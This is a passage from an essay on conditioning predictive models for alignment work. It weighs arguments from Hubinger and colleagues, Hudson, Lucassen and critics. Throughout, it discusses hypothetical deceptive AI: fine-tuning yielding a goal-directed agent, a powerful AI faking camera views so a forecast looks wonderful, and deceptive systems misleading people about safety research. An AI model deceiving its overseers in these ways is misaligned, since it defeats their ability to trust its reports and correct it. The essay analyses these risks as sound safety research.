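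One of the paper's authors had said in that discussion that pre-training or light further training had about a 1% chance of producing a coherent deceptive agent, but then agreed that this was too low and raised it to 5%. The critic's own tentative figure was also 5%, so they disagreed more about the reasons than about the number. The critic's figure was for a model that could replace all human experts through pre-training alone, and the critic's main worry was that such a model would have to do a great deal of hidden reasoning.

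Predicting people can take more ability than being one of them. An actress playing someone accurately has to predict that person's mistakes, but she needn't be prone to them herself. Much of the text on the internet took hours or days to write, but a model has to predict it one token at a time. A model that could predict the best human research might therefore have abilities that none of the researchers had. Human-level output is thus weak evidence of a human-level system, though the extra ability wouldn't make the model deceptive.

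The larger difficulty is that the models people use have had much more training after pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that would get high ratings. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the resulting model is still a predictor, now working under a condition. They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail.

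Fine-tuning a predictive model could fail in two ways. In the first, the model starts by predicting a helpful person, which requires some machinery for planning. Training then removes most of the predicted person, and the model uses the planning machinery directly to choose outputs. In the second, the model has to store the condition in its weights, whereas a prompt would supply it from outside. A complicated condition could take up more room than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what the trainers reward. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the later training might prevent the first failure, because the model would still have to predict text by other people.

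Fine-tuned models often settle on one kind of answer that scores well and stop producing others that would score equally well, whereas a true Bayesian update would keep them all. Hubinger and colleagues think this could be a sign of other systematic differences from Bayesian updating, though they do not consider it dangerous in itself.

They also guessed that later training mostly directed abilities the model already had, at a time when developers used the vast majority of their computing power for pre-training. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, including on long tasks where a program checks the result, so the premise is weaker for the leading models of 2026 than for GPT-3.5.

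According to the persona selection account of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, which keeps part of the older view, a chat model is still predicting a character. Even if this is right, the character is an AI assistant, and the plan needs a model that predicts human researchers. A model trained to predict an AI in every conversation therefore starts from the wrong condition.

The most direct attack on this premise came in a 2024 comment on *The Case for Predictive Models*, a post by Rubi Hudson, who coauthored the 2023 paper. The commenter argued that conditioning can be safer than ordinary training only if users know exactly which condition they are imposing. If they try one prompt after another and keep those whose outputs look better, they end up with a strongly selected output and little idea what they selected for, which amounts to doing reinforcement learning by hand. The commenter also thought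 that models would have to generalise almost exactly in line with the theory, which seemed unlikely.

Hubinger and colleagues accept much of this about rewards. If developers reward helpfulness, the model might be conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI", on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" or on "the following text is helpful", all of which would earn the same reward in training. A prompt is better because users can read it, but the GPT-3.5 trial showed that being able to read the prompt guarantees little.

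Hudson offers a partial defence. An AI that pursues goals has to predict the consequences of its actions, so any dangerous agent must contain a predictive model, and developers might be able to extract it. If models never acquire the causal understanding that good prediction needs, Hudson expects them to stay too weak to be very dangerous, which would leave more time for other approaches. This is a reason to study predictors, but it doesn't show that a user can know what a finished chat model is conditioned on.

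Some of this can be tested experimentally. Hubinger and colleagues suggest checking whether a pre-trained model can do everything a fine-tuned model can, given the right prompt for each task. They also suggest giving a model an extract from an electromagnetism textbook, altered so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with science fiction, repeat what it remembers of the original textbook, or work out the correct physics. Only the last response would follow the condition as the plan requires.

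The commenter did accept a weaker version of the premise, that models might generalise somewhat as if they were conditioned, even after reinforcement learning, and that developers might adjust their training with that in mind. This could make models safer, but it is far less than a reliable method for choosing which world a model predicts.

### Whether human-level work would be enough

Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models able to transform the world will still be below the maximum human level, so that people can use them to make the next ones safe. Their most modest example is a model that imitates a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. People do much better work on their best days than on their worst, and a long run of one person's best days could be very helpful.

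The condition is also plausible if users ask for the days separately. Suppose one working day in ten is that good. A single such day has a probability of 0.1, well above the floor of about 1% in the earlier calculation. Twenty in a row in a single record have a probability of one in 10<sup>20</sup> if the days are independent. The model would then assign more probability to another explanation, such as an AI helping the researcher. Users who want twenty good days therefore have to request separate predictions and combine the results themselves.

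Hudson suggests a use that needs no scientific breakthrough, in which a person proposes a plan, the model predicts what would happen, and the person judges the result. The model only has to forecast better than people do. Hubinger and colleagues add that such a model could warn people about an AI they were planning to release. A prediction that the world will look wonderful after the release is not trustworthy, because a powerful AI could control what the cameras show. A prediction of disaster is more believable, but it would catch only AIs that failed to hide the damage.

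They also consider using short-term predictions to find the arguments most likely to persuade other developers to slow down. That could backfire if the model found persuasive arguments for something false, so people would need to establish that a claim was true before using the model to promote it.

The main objection is that other people might use similar models less carefully in the meantime. A predictor that can write safety research can also write research on building more powerful AI, and Hubinger and colleagues expect very little time to remain once a model can predict a full solution. Other developers would have good reason to copy the leading model, because training a different kind would be expensive and risky. They would have no similar reason to copy its careful conditions, since trying a different prompt costs almost nothing. Even someone inside the leading laboratory might ignore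 those conditions, for example by asking about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity or looking up stock prices for the year they plan to retire.

In a forum exchange about the same difficulty, one reader thought that prompting a future model for a safety textbook dated 2067 would be ridiculously valuable and unlikely to do harm. Another replied that the hard part was proving there were no unsafe prompts, not showing that safe ones existed. Hudson thinks the largest risk may be that nobody uses predictors for safety at all. The laboratory with the best predictor could simply add software that turns it into an agent.

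Lucassen's answer is to treat the risk of a manipulated prediction as one risk among several. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, people can fail by running out of time, by taking some drastic action that goes wrong or by reading a deceptive AI's output. If these have probabilities *t*, *d* and *s*′ and are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

$$(1-t)(1-d)(1-s')$$

Nobody is running such predictions yet, so *s*′ starts at zero, and a small increase does little harm. Suppose *t* is 50% and a prediction would cut it to 40%. The prediction is worth making as long as its risk of manipulation is below one in six, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Lucassen describes this tolerable risk as a new resource that people can use to reduce the larger risks.

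This is a good argument for some use of predictors, even if they don't solve the whole problem. It also implies that this use is limited. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, every unusual thing people do on a model's advice enters the real world's record and leads later models to assign a slightly higher probability to a hidden AI directing events. The paper therefore recommends a few actions with broad effects over many with narrow ones.

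The assumption of independence is more doubtful. People are most likely to run out of time if powerful AI is close, which is also when a prediction is most likely to include a powerful AI.

### Whether people are still the likeliest authors

Hubinger and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own approach. Predicting the future is dangerous if misaligned AI is likely to appear, which is when people need the help. If misaligned AI is unlikely to appear, prediction is safe, but people were probably going to be fine anyway. They write that without some way around this, conditioning does nothing to reduce the overall risk, "since it works only if things were already going to work".

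This is too strong as a general claim. In the table at the start of the section, researchers acting alone fail 86% of the time, yet a two-year prediction contains no powerful AI 93% of the time. The real danger builds up over all the years the researchers need, but the prediction covers only the first few. Users can also condition the model on events they could never bring about, such as the export ban on chip designs.

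The calculation also assumes that the predicted date of AI's arrival is unrelated to the real date. If the model could predict the real date accurately and its users could not, the results would be better than the table shows, because manipulated predictions would occur mainly in worlds where AI was about to arrive and the researchers had little chance in any case. The circularity would remain, since the method helps least where the danger is greatest, but its failures would do less harm.

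Neither answer helps if the model suspects that a deceptive AI already exists. The circularity is also nearly complete when powerful AI is very near, as the example with a two-year average showed. People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore expect the least help from this method, even though they have the most reason to want it.

A second threat to human authorship comes from ordinary AI systems. In Hubinger and colleagues' chess example, an exceptionally strong game implied human players in 1990 and a machine by 2022. Over that period, AI systems both produced more of the games and became better at playing. The same has since happened in programming and mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 write a great deal of working code and produce original proofs.

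Suppose that one human paper in 1,000 meets some high standard. At first, AI systems write one paper in 100, and one in 100,000 of theirs meets the standard. The odds that a paper of that standard has a human author are then 9,900 to 1. Later, AI systems write half of all papers and one in 200 of theirs meets the standard, while the human rate is unchanged. The odds are then 5 to 1 that the author is an AI.

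An AI author is not necessarily deceptive. If one in 1,000 of the AI papers that met the standard came from a deceptive system, the chance of getting one of those papers would be about 0.08%. Users may also not care who wrote code or a formal proof if they can check it. Safety research is harder to check, and a deceptive AI would have the most to gain by misleading people about it.

The commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models* expected a model that works out that the author is an AI to produce poor work rather than dangerous work. It might write as badly as the AI systems in its training data, at about the level of GPT-3.5. This was more plausible when nearly all the AI text on the internet was mediocre. The problem shrinks as that text improves, but the model also becomes more likely to predict an AI author.

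The advocates differ in how much they ask of the predicted author. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose suggests that users could simulate a superhuman alignment researcher and perhaps solve the alignment problem entirely. Such a researcher could still be within the max human level if "superhuman" means better than anyone alive, but Hubinger and colleagues' argument rules this out if it means better than any possible group of people. Jermyn is more cautious, at least when he asks for an ordinary forecast of the field a few years ahead. Lucassen's advice to impose the broadest condition that is sufficient is similarly cautious.

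### Whether developers can find the edge

Even if a useful range exists, developers need to know where it ends. Hubinger and colleagues propose that developers approach that limit gradually by starting with weak models, learning how to condition them, and asking for more as the models improve. Using early models also has the advantage that dangerous AI is further in the future at that point.

They suggest several experiments. Researchers could give a model increasingly unlikely conditions and watch how its predictions change, telling it first that production of graphics chips has fallen significantly, then that all AIs have spontaneously melted, and then that it is currently ancient Greece. They could show a model an expert and an amateur attempt at a task and ask whether a human or an AI produced each one. Or they could tell it that somebody has built advanced nanotechnology and ask who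 did it.

These tests are inexpensive and would show whether a model is more likely to attribute work to a machine when the work is impressive. But they measure the model's answer to a question about authorship, which may differ from the authorship it assumes when it writes a report. They would also have to be repeated for every new model, because the chess example implies that the edge of the useful range moves.

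Decision transformers, which are conditioned on a target score, might give developers finer control. Hubinger and colleagues point out that users could ask for exactly the performance they want instead of the best available, but that a careless user could also easily ask for far better performance than any in the training data. Yang and Zhang's measurements suggest that the control is also imprecise.

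If a model becomes able to imitate a deceptive AI before it can do so convincingly, an early attempt might be clumsy enough to warn developers. Hubinger and colleagues mention provoking such an attempt on purpose but consider this very risky. But a model might imitate the deceptive AI well enough to hide the deception from the start, and then developers would get no warning.

That possibility makes this edge harder to find than most engineering limits. An overloaded bridge bends or cracks, and engineers learn from it. A manipulated report would look like a success, so users would probably ask for more reports. They would have to rely on probabilities that they could not check against observed failures.

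Hubinger and colleagues compare predictors to concrete in bridge building. Suppose a computer simulation shows that steel would make a stronger bridge than concrete, but the simulation is known to model steel less well. The builders might still choose concrete because it is less likely to have a problem nobody has thought of. Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is an easy task to understand, and that almost any other approach would probably have a similar list of problems if people studied it as closely. This is a reasonable argument for preferring predictors to less familiar systems, but it does not show where the useful range ends. Better tools for looking inside models might show this, especially if they let users directly specify a world without other AIs, but no such tools are ready.

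### Whether other methods get there first

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues had reason to expect predictors to be competitive, since the best models seemed to be predictors. If fine-tuning is a form of conditioning, the safe method is a variation on what developers already do, and the extra work is in choosing conditions carefully. Like an agent, a model that predicts people can plan, because people can plan.

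They identify one serious weakness. Models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, but a predicted human would choose steps that suit a human. A model has different strengths, so it might do much better with other steps. Users could condition on a person whose strengths resemble the model's, or on a person who divides the work in a way that suits an AI. Either change would improve the work but make the condition less safe, because the first describes someone who sounds like an AI and the second implies that the predicted world contains one.

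Reinforcement learning can reward any sequence of steps that leads to a correct answer, including sequences no person would write. As developers have put more effort into training models this way, the disadvantage of restricting models to human reasoning has probably grown.

A smaller, commercial problem is that a model faithfully predicting a human assistant would output a claim to be human when asked, and the EU's proposed AI Act included limits on AI systems that pass for people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite the answers, or predicting a human who pretends to be an AI. They worry that conditioning on something as strange as that pretense could itself lead the model to predict an unsafe AI.

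The commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models* made the broadest version of the competitive objection. If the next generation of models, with the best available training, could make safety research ten times faster, users who relied only on conditioning would get less from the same model and might have to wait two more generations for equal results. Everyone would have to agree not to use the earlier model's full abilities, and the later model would be more dangerous simply because it was more capable. On this view, a smaller model with thorough training is safer than a larger one that users only condition.

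Lucassen's formula shows how much the delay matters. Suppose an agent trained by reinforcement learning is available now, and waiting for an equally useful predictor would raise the chance of running out of time from 30% to 45%. Even if the predictor were perfectly safe, waiting would be better only if the agent had more than about a 21% chance of causing a disaster. If the predictor carried some risk too, that threshold would be higher.

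A respondent in the same thread largely accepted the criticism for current models. The respondent also agreed that larger models are riskier, but expected developers to build them anyway, and argued that RLHF would then also become more dangerous because a more capable model is more likely to deceive its trainers. According to the respondent, the work was meant to prepare for problems that powerful predictive models will have, whatever people use them for.

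That is a good reason to study conditioning, but accepting it means giving up most of the claim that conditioning will deliver important research first. AI agents trained with reinforcement learning already do real software and research work in 2026. There appears to be no comparable demonstration of a conditioned predictor producing new safety research. The agents' results don't show that they are safe, and someone who thinks the risk from them is very high could still prefer to wait. But the premise has to be defended by comparing risks, because the agents are ahead on timing.

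### How positions have changed

Few of the people involved have publicly reversed their view. Hudson wrote in 2024 that reactions to the 2023 paper had been mostly positive, but that there was little discussion and the ideas largely failed to catch on. Hudson partly blamed the paper's length, since it had to introduce predictive models before proposing how to use them. By then the authors had mostly moved to other areas, though they remained optimistic, and another alignment researcher was surprised to learn that Hudson was still working on the topic.

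Hudson thought the arguments were as strong as ever, and wanted alignment teams at major laboratories to consider predictors among their options. One commenter under the post still thought about the paper often and considered its problems very relevant, especially the danger that a purely predictive system would predict the output of a deceptive one. The sceptical commenter credited the paper with interesting conceptual work but thought its safety proposal extremely dubious. The two commenters' views are compatible, because the danger of predicting a deceptive AI exists whether or not anyone uses conditioning as a research strategy.

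Hudson's work had moved to self-fulfilling predictions, which it tries to avoid by asking a model for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. That approach needs no invented history or improbable event. Hudson stressed that the 2023 proposal requires predicting unlikely hypothetical worlds, but that people can use predictive models without doing so.
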